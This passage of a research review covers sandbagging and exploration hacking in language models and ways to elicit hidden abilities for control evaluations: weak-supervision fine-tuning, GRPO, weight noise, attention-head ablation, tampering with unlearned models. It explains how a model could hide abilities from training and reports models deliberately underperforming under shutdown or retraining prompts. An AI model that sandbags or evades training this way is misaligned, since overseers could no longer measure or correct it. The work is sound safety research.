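Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers fine-tune models on the evaluation task for now, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. They still consider detection important. A developer that found a scheming model would want to respond to the scheming as well as correct the test score. Detection could also help show whether the elicitation had worked. Without it, a red team can only keep trying new examples and methods until the score stops rising. That can happen while most of the ability is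 still hidden, as it did with Le and colleagues' circuit-broken model.

We can't estimate how often any of this would happen from the auditing game, because it had one blue team and, counting the practice game, ten models, and both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. The tasks also had clear right answers. A schemer might be easier to catch if it had to reason in writing about when to sandbag, or harder to catch if it adapted to the tests.

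### When good demonstrations are scarce

A demonstration from a stronger model was easy to get in the auditing game. But a developer testing its most capable model may have no stronger model to provide one, and its staff may be unable to do the task as well as the model being tested.

Combining weak demonstrations with reinforcement learning looks promising. Greenblatt and colleagues had already found that a little fine-tuning on mediocre examples often made reinforcement learning faster and more successful. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) develops this idea with sandbagging models that work on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming under a less capable supervisor. The models first learn from the supervisor's demonstrations and then undergo reinforcement learning.

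The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally* reports that this recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance. The demonstrations seem to get the model to make real attempts again. Some of those attempts are better than the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning can reward them. Fine-tuning alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model, as the inequality for close imitation predicts.

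A red team can also train only on a weak model's successes. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, used filtered solutions from a smaller model to restore the coding ability of models that had resisted reinforcement learning. This method requires the weaker model to succeed at the task sometimes, so it can't provide demonstrations of a kind of attack that no available model or person has ever carried out.

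According to the summary published by MATS, a research fellowship programme, the combined method works only if the model can't distinguish training from deployment. A model that can tell them apart may do its best in training and go back to sandbagging afterwards. In a control evaluation, the red team needs the fine-tuned model to keep trying during the test. The red team designs both the training and the test, so it can at least make them look alike.

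Fine-tuning on demonstrations is harder with a model that reasons at length before answering, because a demonstrator can provide a good answer but not the reasoning the model would have produced. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* compares ways of fine-tuning a model whose reasoning people can't read. The most promising one trains on answers without reasoning. But the model does reason when it is tested, which gives it an obvious way to tell training from testing. Training on another model's reasoning might avoid that difference, but Taylor and colleagues warn that it could disrupt a style of reasoning the model depends on.

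For open-ended work such as research, a developer may be unable to produce any example answers. Taylor and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning if people can at least judge the results. If they can't, the developer would have to train on tasks it can check and hope the effect carries over to tasks it can't, which did not happen with Oak.

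## Whether reinforcement learning recovers hidden abilities without demonstrations

A red team without good demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own attempts and the team only has to recognise a successful one. This suits a control evaluation, where the test environment can record whether an attack did damage and whether the safeguards caught it. But because training depends on the model's own attempts, a model that is hiding an ability can influence what it learns.

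### When demonstrations run out

Humans cannot demonstrate an attack beyond human skill, so the examples have to come from the model itself. Redwood Research points to AlphaGo, which reached superhuman strength at Go by learning from games it had generated.

Long chains of reasoning are also hard to demonstrate, and Redwood Research thinks it would cost too much to get them from anything other than a reasoning model. Future models may reason in idiosyncratic English, according to *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, or in a continuous space of numbers with no words to copy. Long agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, are similarly hard to demonstrate. A person could record a whole day's work on a server, but the person's approach might not be the best one for the model.

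### Learning from a group of attempts

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same problem several times and training compares the results. Suppose attempt $i$ earns the reward $R_i$, and the rewards in its group have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Jang and colleagues give the attempt's advantage as

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

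where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, with a success earning 1 and a failure earning 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success then has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4, so a single lucky attempt has a large effect. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

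GRPO also penalises the model for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model before this training. When the advantages are zero, only the penalty remains, and it pulls the model back towards its old behaviour.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of eight with at least one success | Expected successes in 10,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 8,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 800 |
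| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 80 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.08 |

Eighty successes may be enough for learning to start. At a success rate of one in a million, more than nine runs in ten would end without any successes. Larger groups would change this only if the total number of attempts also grew.

Demonstrations avoid the problem because their effect doesn't depend on the model finding the answer first. Let $p$ be the probability that the model takes a successful approach, and write $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a score that training can raise. Reinforcement learning in its simplest form increases $p$ itself, which has a slope of $p(1-p)$ with respect to $z$. Fine-tuning on a demonstration increases $\log p$, which has a slope of $1-p$. When $p$ is one in a million, the slope for the demonstration is a million times as large.

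Finer grading also makes reinforcement learning more effective. Suppose the reward for a piece of code is the number of tests it passes out of ten. Six attempts pass two tests each, one passes three and one passes only one. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the attempt that passed three has an advantage of +2, even though it failed the other seven. Jang and colleagues found it harder for models to resist training on coding tasks with several tests per problem than on multiple-choice questions. A red team could give partial credit for each stage of an attack, though this would help less if the model's best attack had nothing in common with its ordinary ones.

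### How a model could keep an ability out of training

A model that engages in exploration hacking deliberately keeps its success rate near the value in the bottom row of the table. Redwood Research imagines a model that discovered an unknown flaw in Linux while learning from its code. A developer then rewards the model for breaking into a Linux machine. Training can only reinforce attacks that the model tries, so the model can save the flaw for later by leaving it out of every attempt.

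This is easy for the model because it can identify exactly what to avoid, and because its other attempts look nothing like an attack on that flaw. Random variation in its output is therefore very unlikely to produce a working attack. If the successful action were only slightly different from the model's usual ones, the model might produce it by chance, and training on a similar action might also make it more likely.

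A model that doesn't know which action would succeed has a much harder time avoiding it. If one of ten approaches works and the model picks at random, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight attempts will use the right one. The model could stick to one approach, but then it would not find out which of the others was better. Redwood Research is therefore fairly unworried about models that try not to learn new skills, but more pessimistic about getting models to reveal something they already know. This is a problem for control evaluations, which mainly deal with attacks the model already knows.

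Exploration hacking seems to require less skill than gradient hacking, since the model has to control only what it writes. But it has to be very consistent. If it slips once in every 1,000 attempts and each slip succeeds, 10,000 groups of eight attempts will contain about 80 successes, and training on each one makes further slips more likely.

A hidden ability may not always show up as a flat score. Jang and colleagues point out that a model might let its score rise during training but keep it below the best it can do, so the training appears to have worked.

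### What helped the evaluators

In a study published in April 2026, Jang and colleagues found that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could keep their scores well below their real ability while still performing normally on other tasks. These were all Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters, and the researchers used a single implementation of GRPO. They leave tests of other reinforcement learning algorithms to future work, and stronger methods might have recovered more of the hidden ability.

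Supervised fine-tuning quickly undid the resistance. On a set of biology questions, 10 steps raised accuracy from 80% to 98%, the same level that reinforcement learning had reached with a model that was not resisting. The step count may understate the amount of training, because each step can use many examples and the researchers had 2,560. Half of the examples came from the situation in which the model held back, and a red team might not know how to reproduce that situation with a real schemer. In a coding setting, 80 to 100 steps on a smaller model's successful solutions restored full performance.

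These results are less useful where reinforcement learning is needed. In an online summary of the study, Jang, Falck and colleagues acknowledge that for long, difficult tasks, good demonstrations are "precisely what RL is meant to discover".

The researchers also tested whether random noise would expose the resisting models. They added increasing amounts of noise to the weights and measured coding accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily when a model was trying its best, but when it was holding back, moderate noise raised accuracy before larger amounts ruined it. A tester could treat such a rise as a warning sign.

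However, the researchers added noise only to the adapter in which they had trained the behaviour. A tester who knew the behaviour was in the adapter could have removed the adapter and recovered the original model. A real schemer's tendency to hold back could be spread throughout its weights, and adding noise to all of them would also damage the abilities the tester wanted to measure. Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker effect in the auditing game, which suggests that testers shouldn't expect the adapter result to carry over.

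Catching these models did not require access to the weights. A separate language model given only their final answers could reliably distinguish them from smaller models performing at full ability. The resisting models' written reasoning also included explicit plans to underperform, which made them easier to catch than a model that concealed its plans would be.

### Whether current models hold back unprompted

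Jang and colleagues also tested commercial models that nobody had trained to resist. In one experiment, the prompt described a simulated training run in which a high score would lead to shutdown or retraining. With few other hints, most models either answered honestly or avoided sharing dangerous knowledge by refusing or giving wrong answers. The researchers then added encouragement to think strategically and a plan for underperforming. Accuracy fell by up to about 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models could therefore carry out the plan, but only after the prompt had largely supplied it.

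In another experiment, twelve models had to learn about their training by reading files. A judge model classified 17.9% of responses as exploration hacking when the files contained the least information, 18.8% when they contained more, and 23.3% when they contained the most. Each model had 20 trials per condition, so the counts were 43, 45 and 56 out of 240, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

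The researchers conclude that current models are not spontaneously inclined to hack exploration. The models varied considerably, and the researchers had designed the scenario to provoke self-preservation, which helps reconcile the 18% rate with that conclusion. Many of the models reasoned about their training but did not then deliberately do worse.

Holding back in 18% of attempts also wouldn't defeat training. If attempts are independent, a model would hold back in all eight attempts at a problem only about one time in a million. On problems the model can solve, the other attempts would give training plenty of successes to reinforce. But these findings apply only to the models tested, which newer ones have since replaced, and the inclination to hold back could change from one release to the next.

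### Getting a reluctant model to explore

The experiments with weak supervisors suggested that a weaker model's demonstrations can help reinforcement learning get started. Suppose a weaker model that the developer trusts solves each problem in 5% of its attempts. With 50 attempts per problem, it will solve about 92% of the problems at least once, and the red team can train the stronger model on those solutions. If this raises the stronger model's success rate from one in a million to one in 100, successes will appear in 7.7% of groups, and reinforcement learning can then raise the rate further.

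For longer tasks, Redwood Research suggests that people could make small corrections to the model's own work or rate individual subtasks, which would be easier than demonstrating the whole job. It also hopes that rewarding the model for one action it had been avoiding will lead it to avoid fewer others, which can then be rewarded too, and so on.

There is little evidence of such a cascade so far. Reinforcement learning on password-locked models needed a reasonable number of attempts, but not few enough to suggest a cascade. In the Linux example, demonstrations of ordinary attacks would reveal the hidden flaw only if they made the model less willing to hold back in general.

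Several models could also explore together, with the developer training all of them on the best attempt any of them made. Suppose four models make 500 attempts each, and only one of them ever uses a certain successful approach, in 1% of its attempts. That approach would appear about five times, and all four models would learn from it. To prevent this, the models would have to coordinate on exactly what to avoid, and do so again whenever training changed them. Redwood Research expects this method to help much less when the action to avoid is obvious to all the models. Models trained on the same data, for example, might well all have learned about the same flaw.

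Testers can also make the model's choices more random by raising the temperature, the constant that divides the scores behind the token probabilities. For a choice between two options, a temperature of 2 turns odds of one in a million into one in a thousand. But every other choice becomes more random too. If a working attack takes 1,000 tokens, and each token now has a 1% chance of ruining it, only about one attempted attack in 23,000 will work. The overall success rate would then be lower than before. A tester might do better by raising the temperature only where the model chooses an approach, but would have to guess where that is.

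Adding noise to the model's weights or activations is another way to force it to explore. Redwood Research considers this a reasonable experiment that takes few resources, though its initial results were negative. Noise could still be very valuable if it made a model reveal a secret it was processing but not writing down.

Any of these methods might also teach the model something it didn't know, which would make it a stronger adversary than the model the developer plans to deploy.

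### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which describes how the company releases its Inkling models, gives this as a reason for robust safety testing. OpenAI faced the same problem in August 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models, and used reinforcement learning to estimate the worst an attacker could do with the larger one, gpt-oss-120b.

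Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained it further on cybersecurity and on biology with web browsing.

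The model's biology scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's four main biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Training on 264 hacking challenges achieved very little. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of the larger simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. They estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. A scheming model would rarely get that many tries if its failures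 attracted attention.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card*, the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High level in either area, even after robust fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have underestimated the model because their training data was limited and their tools simple.

OpenAI wanted to know what people could do with the model, and did not test whether the model was resisting. If the model had been hiding its hacking ability, reinforcement learning might have produced the same flat scores. Jang and colleagues modelled one of their experiments on OpenAI's biology training, so their finding about resistance is directly relevant to this method.

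OpenAI had some evidence that gpt-oss wasn't hiding an ability to hack. Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned it on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and on versions of those attempts that gpt-oss had reworded to be more like its own writing. Neither set of examples improved its performance. Demonstrations have usually brought out hidden abilities in other experiments, so this suggests that gpt-oss was not very good at hacking. It could still have been hiding an approach that the demonstrations didn't include.

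METR (2025) reviewed the method for OpenAI under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, nine of which OpenAI reported adopting. In response to one, OpenAI added training data closer to an important biology test. Another was to separate failures caused by refusal from failures caused by lack of ability. METR also asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them. METR could therefore assess how thoroughly OpenAI had tried to bring out the model's abilities, but not how close the results came to the level OpenAI would have considered dangerous.

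## What gradients, noise and internal perturbations reveal that prompts do not

When training does not raise a model's score, as happened with gpt-oss on hacking challenges, a red team needs another way to tell whether the model is weak or holding back. If the team has access to the weights, it can disturb the activations, add noise to the weights or switch off parts of the model, and see whether the score changes. Che and colleagues' study of model tampering contains the largest comparison of such methods with prompting.

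### Suppressed knowledge in 65 models

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning techniques to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which try to remove the model's knowledge of hazardous biology and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. They saved eight versions of the model during training with each technique and added one that other researchers had released, for a total of 65.

They then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven methods. Five used only the prompt: three automated searches for effective strings, a language model that wrote and revised prompts, and a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. One perturbed the numerical form of the input, one perturbed activations at an early layer, and one deleted some less important weights. The last three fine-tuned the model, one of them on Wikipedia text unrelated to the test.

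The original model answered 70% of the questions on a multiple-choice biology test correctly. After representation rerouting, an unlearning technique that redirects the model's internal states on the unwanted topic, it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. The best of the five prompting methods raised this to 28%, recovering about 5% of the lost score, so a tester limited to text would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best of the six tampering methods raised the score from 26% to 66%, recovering about 91% of the loss.

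Prompting did better against some other techniques. One unlearned model went from 24% to 38% with the best prompting method and to 71% with the best tampering method. A technique called TAR held tampering to 36%, but its models struggled to write fluently. Che and colleagues published the study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, with the same main findings in the abstract as in the preprint.

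### How much of the gain came from fine-tuning

The 66% is the best result from six methods, and most of the gain probably came from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone recovered more than 30 percentage points for every unlearning technique that left the model usable. For representation rerouting, that is at least three quarters of the 40-point gain.

Recovery was also very fast. A single training step on 64 examples raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight techniques. The examples came from biology papers without the hazardous material, so one step could hardly have taught the model what the test covered. Che and colleagues say that all fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings also includes runs of 25 to 50 steps on 400 examples. This discrepancy does not affect the single-step result.

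Perturbing the activations or the input's numerical form, deleting weights, and fine-tuning on unrelated text all tended to work best on the models most vulnerable to prompts. A tester could therefore use any of these methods to rank models by how easily a new prompt might bring the knowledge back. Fine-tuning on biology papers was better for estimating how much knowledge was left.

### Three components behind eleven methods

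A tester would learn something new from each of the eleven methods if they exploited unrelated weaknesses. To measure the overlap, Che and colleagues made a table with one row per model and one column per method, where each entry $A_{ij}$ was the number of points that method $j$ added to model $i$'s score. They subtracted each column's average and gave more weight to models that had lost the biology knowledge but kept their other abilities.

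Principal component analysis then looks for a few patterns that, added together in different amounts, come close to reproducing the whole table. If $\lambda_k$ is the variation that the $k$-th pattern accounts for,

$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3}{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_{11}} = 0.89.$$

Three numbers per model are nearly enough to predict how all eleven methods will do. If the methods were unrelated and varied equally, three components would explain only about 27% of the variance. The first component seems to separate the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers from the other methods. A red team that has already tried several prompt searches would probably learn more from fine-tuning the model than from another search.

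The overlap may be smaller for other models. All 65 came from the same original model, and most were snapshots from eight training runs, so they probably had fewer distinct weaknesses than 65 unrelated models would.

### Predicting attacks that nobody had tried

None of the unlearned models had been trained against the five prompting methods, so Che and colleagues used these methods to represent attacks that a developer might not foresee. Fine-tuning on biology papers did at least as well as the best prompt on 64 of the 65 models, counting the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning.

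The UK AI Security Institute supplied a harder test, a prompting attack whose details only its staff knew. Fine-tuning matched or beat the attack on 60 of 65 models. The attack did better on the other five, so a developer who treated the fine-tuned score as an upper limit would have been wrong about them. Activation perturbations also predicted this attack less well than they predicted the public attacks, though deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text still gave a useful indication.

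Predictions did not carry over well to the institute's own biology evaluation. Once the researchers controlled for each model's ordinary biology score, most tampering methods did little to help predict its result on that evaluation. A red team that perturbs a model while it attempts one kind of attack can expect to learn little about its ability to carry out another.

Tampering added some information for a team that already had prompts. With four methods as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual worst-case prompting success rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when tampering was included. Tampering didn't help predict average success, probably because the prompting methods were so similar to one another.

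Che and colleagues also tried the eleven methods on nine models, eight of which had been trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again usually beat the five prompting methods, but with so few models they found no clear correlation between how well tampering and prompting worked. A commercial multi-turn attack was generally at least as effective as tampering. Whether tampering sets an upper limit on what prompting can achieve therefore seems to depend on the kind of prompting, and a scheming model in deployment would often have many turns to work with.

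### Training models to withstand perturbations

Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well while an adversary perturbs its activations. It offers indirect evidence about unforeseen failures, because if it protects a model against attacks not used in training, internal perturbations must have something in common with those attacks. Che et al. cite three 2024 studies (Xhonneux et al., Casper et al. and Sheshadri et al.) that used it to improve defences against new types of attack.

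Their own results are less encouraging. They used one unlearning technique, RMU, with and without latent adversarial training.

| Biology score | RMU | RMU with latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 26% | 32% |
| After the best prompting method | 34% | 39% |
| After the best tampering method | 57% | 64% |

Prompting added 8 points without the extra training and 7 with it, while tampering added 31 and 32 respectively. The extra training left more of the knowledge in place and made almost no difference to how much an attack could add. This is only one pair of models, and other settings might have worked better, but a developer could not assume from this result that a model trained this way is safe against attacks nobody has thought of.

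Training a model against perturbations also makes those perturbations less useful as a test. A model that has learned to withstand changes at one layer may pass a test at that layer and still fail at another. A developer who trains this way would benefit from reserving some layers and types of perturbation for testing.

### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Gradients can also help to estimate how often ordinary inputs would lead to a particular output. This matters for a model like the one in Balesni and colleagues' example, which attacks at one opportunity in 10,000. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in normal use, and let $B$ be the set of inputs that produce the unwanted output. Instead of sampling from $p$, the tester samples from another distribution, $q$, in which such inputs are more common, and corrects for the difference:

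$$P(B) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[x \in B]\right].$$

The formula is exact if $q$ gives every input in $B$ some chance of appearing. This method is called importance sampling. The gradient helps choose $q$ by showing which words in the input would raise the score of the unwanted output.

Suppose the output appears only when three particular words occur together, and each occurs independently in 1% of inputs. The true probability is one in a million. If the gradient points to all three words, the tester can include each of them half the time. One sample in eight will then produce the output, and each success counts as

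$$\frac{0.01^3}{0.5^3} = 0.000008.$$

The average is again one in a million. With 1,000 samples, the typical error is about 8% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would take more than 140 million inputs to be as accurate.

Now suppose a code word occurring in nine of every million inputs also produces the output, but the gradient does not reveal it. The true probability is then ten in a million. The tester has no reason to make the code word more common, so it will almost certainly be missing from the 1,000 samples. The estimate will still be about one in a million, with an apparent error of 8%. A tester would make the same underestimate with a model that was hiding a trigger.

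A tester could instead record the score of the unwanted output on ordinary inputs and extrapolate. If the scores follow a bell curve whose average is five standard deviations below the level that produces the output, the probability of the output is about one in 3.5 million. But if the standard deviation is 10% larger than estimated, the probability is nearly ten times as high. The bell curve would also not account for a trigger that moves the score suddenly.

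Both methods work best when the output is a single token. An attack that takes thousands of tokens has no simple score to differentiate, and different wordings could do the same damage. A control evaluation seldom needs to estimate how likely the model is to attack, because its adversary is supposed to attack at every opportunity. The estimate would matter more to a developer who wanted to use the model's good intentions as evidence of safety.

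### Adding noise to the weights

Testers have to choose a score to raise when they search with gradients, but not when they add noise. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024, published at NeurIPS 2025), Tice, Kreer and colleagues add a random number to each weight and give the model an ordinary test. They repeat the test at 100 increasing levels of noise, up to the point where the model becomes incoherent, and run the whole series five times with different random numbers. They then divide the best accuracy with noise by the accuracy without it to get an improvement ratio, which Taylor and colleagues later used in the auditing game.

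Noise should almost never greatly improve a model that is already doing its best. A sandbagging model needs both its ability and some mechanism for holding back, and noise may break the mechanism while most of the ability survives. Tice and colleagues offer this as the likely explanation but do not trace the mechanism inside the models.

A made-up example shows why they try several sets of random numbers. A model scores 30% when it sandbags and 80% when it tries. At a certain noise level, 40% of random draws stop the sandbagging but also cost the model 10 points of ability. The average score is then

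$$0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 46\%.$$

There is a 92% chance that at least one of five draws stops the sandbagging, so the best score will usually be about 70%. But on a more delicate task, the same noise might reduce the model's ability to 30%, and the tester would see no improvement. Tice and colleagues warn that the pattern may be weaker on harder tasks for this reason.

The tests covered models prompted to underperform, two password-locked models, and one model that had only an incentive to underperform. Some of their improvement ratios are listed below.

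| Model | Why it held back | Test | Ratio when trying | Ratio when holding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Instruction | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Phi-3-medium | Instruction | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Password lock | School mathematics | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | Password lock | Hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large | Incentive | School mathematics | 1.08 | 1.52 |

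Noise improved every model's performance more when the model was sandbagging than when it was trying. The largest relative gains are partly due to low starting scores, since a score can rise tenfold only if it starts below 10%. A schemer that wanted to look mediocre would start much higher, leaving less room for relative gain.

Mistral Large is the most relevant case because nobody told it to underperform. The prompt asked for its best work, but the model also read a warning in a file that developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored too well. Without added noise, it solved about two thirds of 30 problems. Two of the noisy versions solved all 30 and no longer mentioned the warning in their written reasoning.

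This result comes from one model on a small test, and Tice and colleagues lacked the resources for enough runs to give error bars. The behaviour was also fragile, since the model returned to full performance when they deleted a prompt phrase reminding it that someone was monitoring its answers. The model openly explained in its reasoning why it was giving wrong answers, so anyone reading that reasoning would have caught the model without using noise.

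Results varied between runs. In 82% of cases, a single series of noise levels gave a sandbagging model a higher ratio than any seen in its honest counterpart. The figure was 96% on school science and 58% on school mathematics, which requires several steps of reasoning. A simple classifier using only the ratio was right 85% of the time with one series and 96% with five. The sandbaggers' scores kept improving with more random draws, up to the limit of 100 draws tested.

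### Weaker results in later studies

Later attempts to use noise have been less successful. In the auditing game, noise raised Cedar's accuracy by as much as a quarter on two sets of tasks. However, Taylor and colleagues saw similar, usually smaller, gains when they gave Cedar the password that stopped it from sandbagging. Noise could apparently also improve a model that was performing below its best without sandbagging. They think that with great effort noise might have worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on the evaluation task, but with false alarms.

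Niyigaba and colleagues used noise as a comparison for their method. Noise improved the performance of three of the four models they had prompted to sandbag. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 27% to 56% on MMLU, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell slightly. Llama-3.3-70B's score rose from about 17% to 41% on average, but with a standard deviation of 19 points across five trials.

Noise recovered little performance when the sandbagging was built into the weights. Two password-locked models scored about 16%, far below what simple prompts had achieved, and two circuit-broken models scored almost zero. The comparison somewhat understates how well noise works, because Niyigaba and colleagues report the average of five trials, while Tice and colleagues keep the best. But picking the best trial would not have raised the circuit-broken models' scores much, because they hardly varied.

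A schemer that learned during its main training to hold back would probably be more like these models than like one following a prompt. The clear noise signal described earlier in models that resisted reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether noise would expose such a schemer, because the researchers knew which part of the model to disturb.

### Switching off selected attention heads

If random changes do too much damage, testers could try to find the parts of the model involved in sandbagging. Niyigaba and colleagues looked for attention heads whose outputs differ when a model sandbags. They gave each model the same 400 questions twice, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with a reason to answer wrongly, and recorded the output of every head just before the model answered.

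They then measured how strongly each pair of heads varied together across the questions, and linked the most strongly related quarter of all pairs. A standard algorithm sorted the heads into groups that were closely related when the model was honest. For each head $i$, they calculated $k_i$, its number of links within its own group as a share of all the links it could have, and compared the two conditions:

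$$\Delta_i = k_i^{\text{sandbagging}} - k_i^{\text{honest}}.$$

With all four models and all four sorting algorithms, heads had fewer links within their groups on average when the model sandbagged. The drop was between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points, whereas rewording the honest instructions changed the average by at most 0.24.

The researchers then switched off the heads that had lost the most links, by setting their output to zero at the last token of the prompt. This raised the MMLU scores of models told to sandbag, from 24% to 53% for Mistral-24B and from 27% to 65% for Qwen3-32B. Switching off the same number of random heads left both scores roughly unchanged. In another experiment, which used all 13,228 questions in the MMLU test set, Mistral-24B gained only 12 to 18 points.

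Besides random heads, Niyigaba and colleagues switched off heads that matched the chosen ones in layer, number of links or output size, in case one of these properties explained why the chosen heads worked. In the main experiment, switching off the chosen heads worked better than the average of 20 random sets of each kind, for every model and sorting algorithm. When the models were answering honestly, it reduced their performance by at most 1.25 percentage points.

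This method is a borderline case of interpretability. Testers don't have to know what any head does, and the evidence that the method works is a higher score, which would count even if the theory about groups of heads were wrong. But before they can choose the heads, testers need to know when the model is honest and when it is sandbagging. Treating the lost links themselves as a sign of sandbagging would mean interpreting the model's internal state.

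With a real schemer, testers would not have a reliable honest condition. Niyigaba and colleagues tested password-locked models without using the password. For the honest condition, they instead wrote the beginning of the model's answer, which recovers some of the hidden ability. On the two ordinary locked models, switching off heads as well added at most half a point to the result from this prompt alone.

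The circuit-broken chat model was harder to unlock by prompting, and the choice of heads mattered much more for it. Switching off the heads with the largest drop in links gave a score of 37%, compared with 4% for the heads whose activations had changed most. Tan and colleagues' steering method, which works on one layer at a time, failed at every layer of a circuit-broken model because circuit breaking changes the whole internal state across many layers.

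Testers can also train only the selected heads, which seems to require fewer demonstrations. With four examples, Qwen3-32B trained this way averaged 70% on MMLU with a standard deviation of about 1 point, compared with 64% and 19 points for full fine-tuning. With sixteen examples, full fine-tuning did better, reaching 74% compared with 71% for selected heads, so a red team with plenty of good examples would have little need to look for the right heads.

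### False alarms and what remains after fine-tuning

Noise separated sandbagging from honest models more reliably in the experiments by Tice and colleagues than in the auditing game. In the experiments by Tice and colleagues, every sandbagging model had an average ratio above 1.15 and every honest one was below it. In the auditing game, the averages given earlier, 1.094 with sandbagging and 1.038 without, had standard deviations of 0.116 and 0.076. If the ratios roughly followed bell curves, a threshold of 1.15 would have caught about 31% of the sandbagging cases and flagged 7% of the honest ones. If 5 in every 100 cases were sandbagging, there would be about four false alarms for each correct one.

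This measure also made the auditing game's sandbaggers harder to expose, because they imitated a weaker model instead of failing outright. A model that lowers its score from 80% to 60% can reach a ratio of at most 1.33 by recovering what it hid.

False alarms are harder to assess for the other methods. All 65 models in the tampering study descended from one that knew the biology, so Che and colleagues could measure how often perturbations recovered real knowledge, but not how often they would make a model seem to have knowledge it lacked. Niyigaba and colleagues show that switching off heads has little effect on an honest model's score, but they did not have anyone try to identify the sandbagging models without being told which they were.

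For a red team that only wants a strong adversary, a false alarm just creates some extra work. If fine-tuning has stopped raising the score but adding noise or switching off heads raises it further, the team knows the adversary was not at full strength, whether or not the model was deliberately hiding anything. The team can then keep the improved version or go back to training. Perturbing the activations is more useful to a developer who worries about unforeseen prompts than to this red team, because a fine-tuned adversary needs no special prompt to attack.

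If none of these methods raises the score, the team learns much less than if one does. Noise recovered nothing from the circuit-broken models, although fine-tuning showed that they still had hidden abilities. Noise is also slow to test on realistic attacks, because five series of 100 noise levels require running the whole test 500 times. That is easy with multiple-choice questions but could be impractical when each attempt takes a model several hours.

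## Whether a model built by the red team can stand for a scheming one

An adversary at full strength is still a different model from the one the developer plans to deploy. The conservative argument requires only that the adversary be at least as dangerous as the real model would be if it schemed. Poor safeguards can pass the test if the adversary is weaker than that, while a much stronger adversary can make good safeguards fail, and the developer may then shelve a model it could have contained. Trusting poor safeguards could lead to a catastrophe, whereas a developer that rejects good ones mostly loses money and useful work, so a red team in doubt should prefer the stronger adversary.

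### Why the adversary may be too weak

Redwood Research raises two doubts about practising on model organisms, and both apply here. A real schemer may hold back by a different mechanism than the red team's model does, and it may have abilities that no prompt or training has brought out. The mechanism matters, since the fine-tuning that unlocked Le and colleagues' password-locked models largely failed on their circuit-broken one.

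The adversary may also lack strategies that only the real model would find. According to Redwood Research, AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so recordings of the experts might be poor examples for the agents. Models also contain knowledge that a hurried tester would not discover. Redwood Research imagines a model that can identify who runs an anonymous Twitter account from its writing style.

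Reinforcement learning could find such strategies, but there may be too many possibilities to search. Redwood Research suggests guiding the search with two more fine-tuned models. One proposes strategies that people would think of given plenty of time, and the other checks whether the model under test carries them out as well as expected. If the tested model does suspiciously badly, a person writes better examples for it to learn from. This would make it harder for a model to avoid a known strategy, but would not help with strategies that no person would have proposed.

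### Why it may be too strong

Fine-tuning can give the red team's model a skill the real model never had. Redwood Research thinks even GPT-2, a model from 2019, could learn to behave harmfully whenever the date "2024" appears in its prompt. If a red team trained a model to do this and then tested whether it could wait for a date before attacking, the test would mostly measure the effect of that training.

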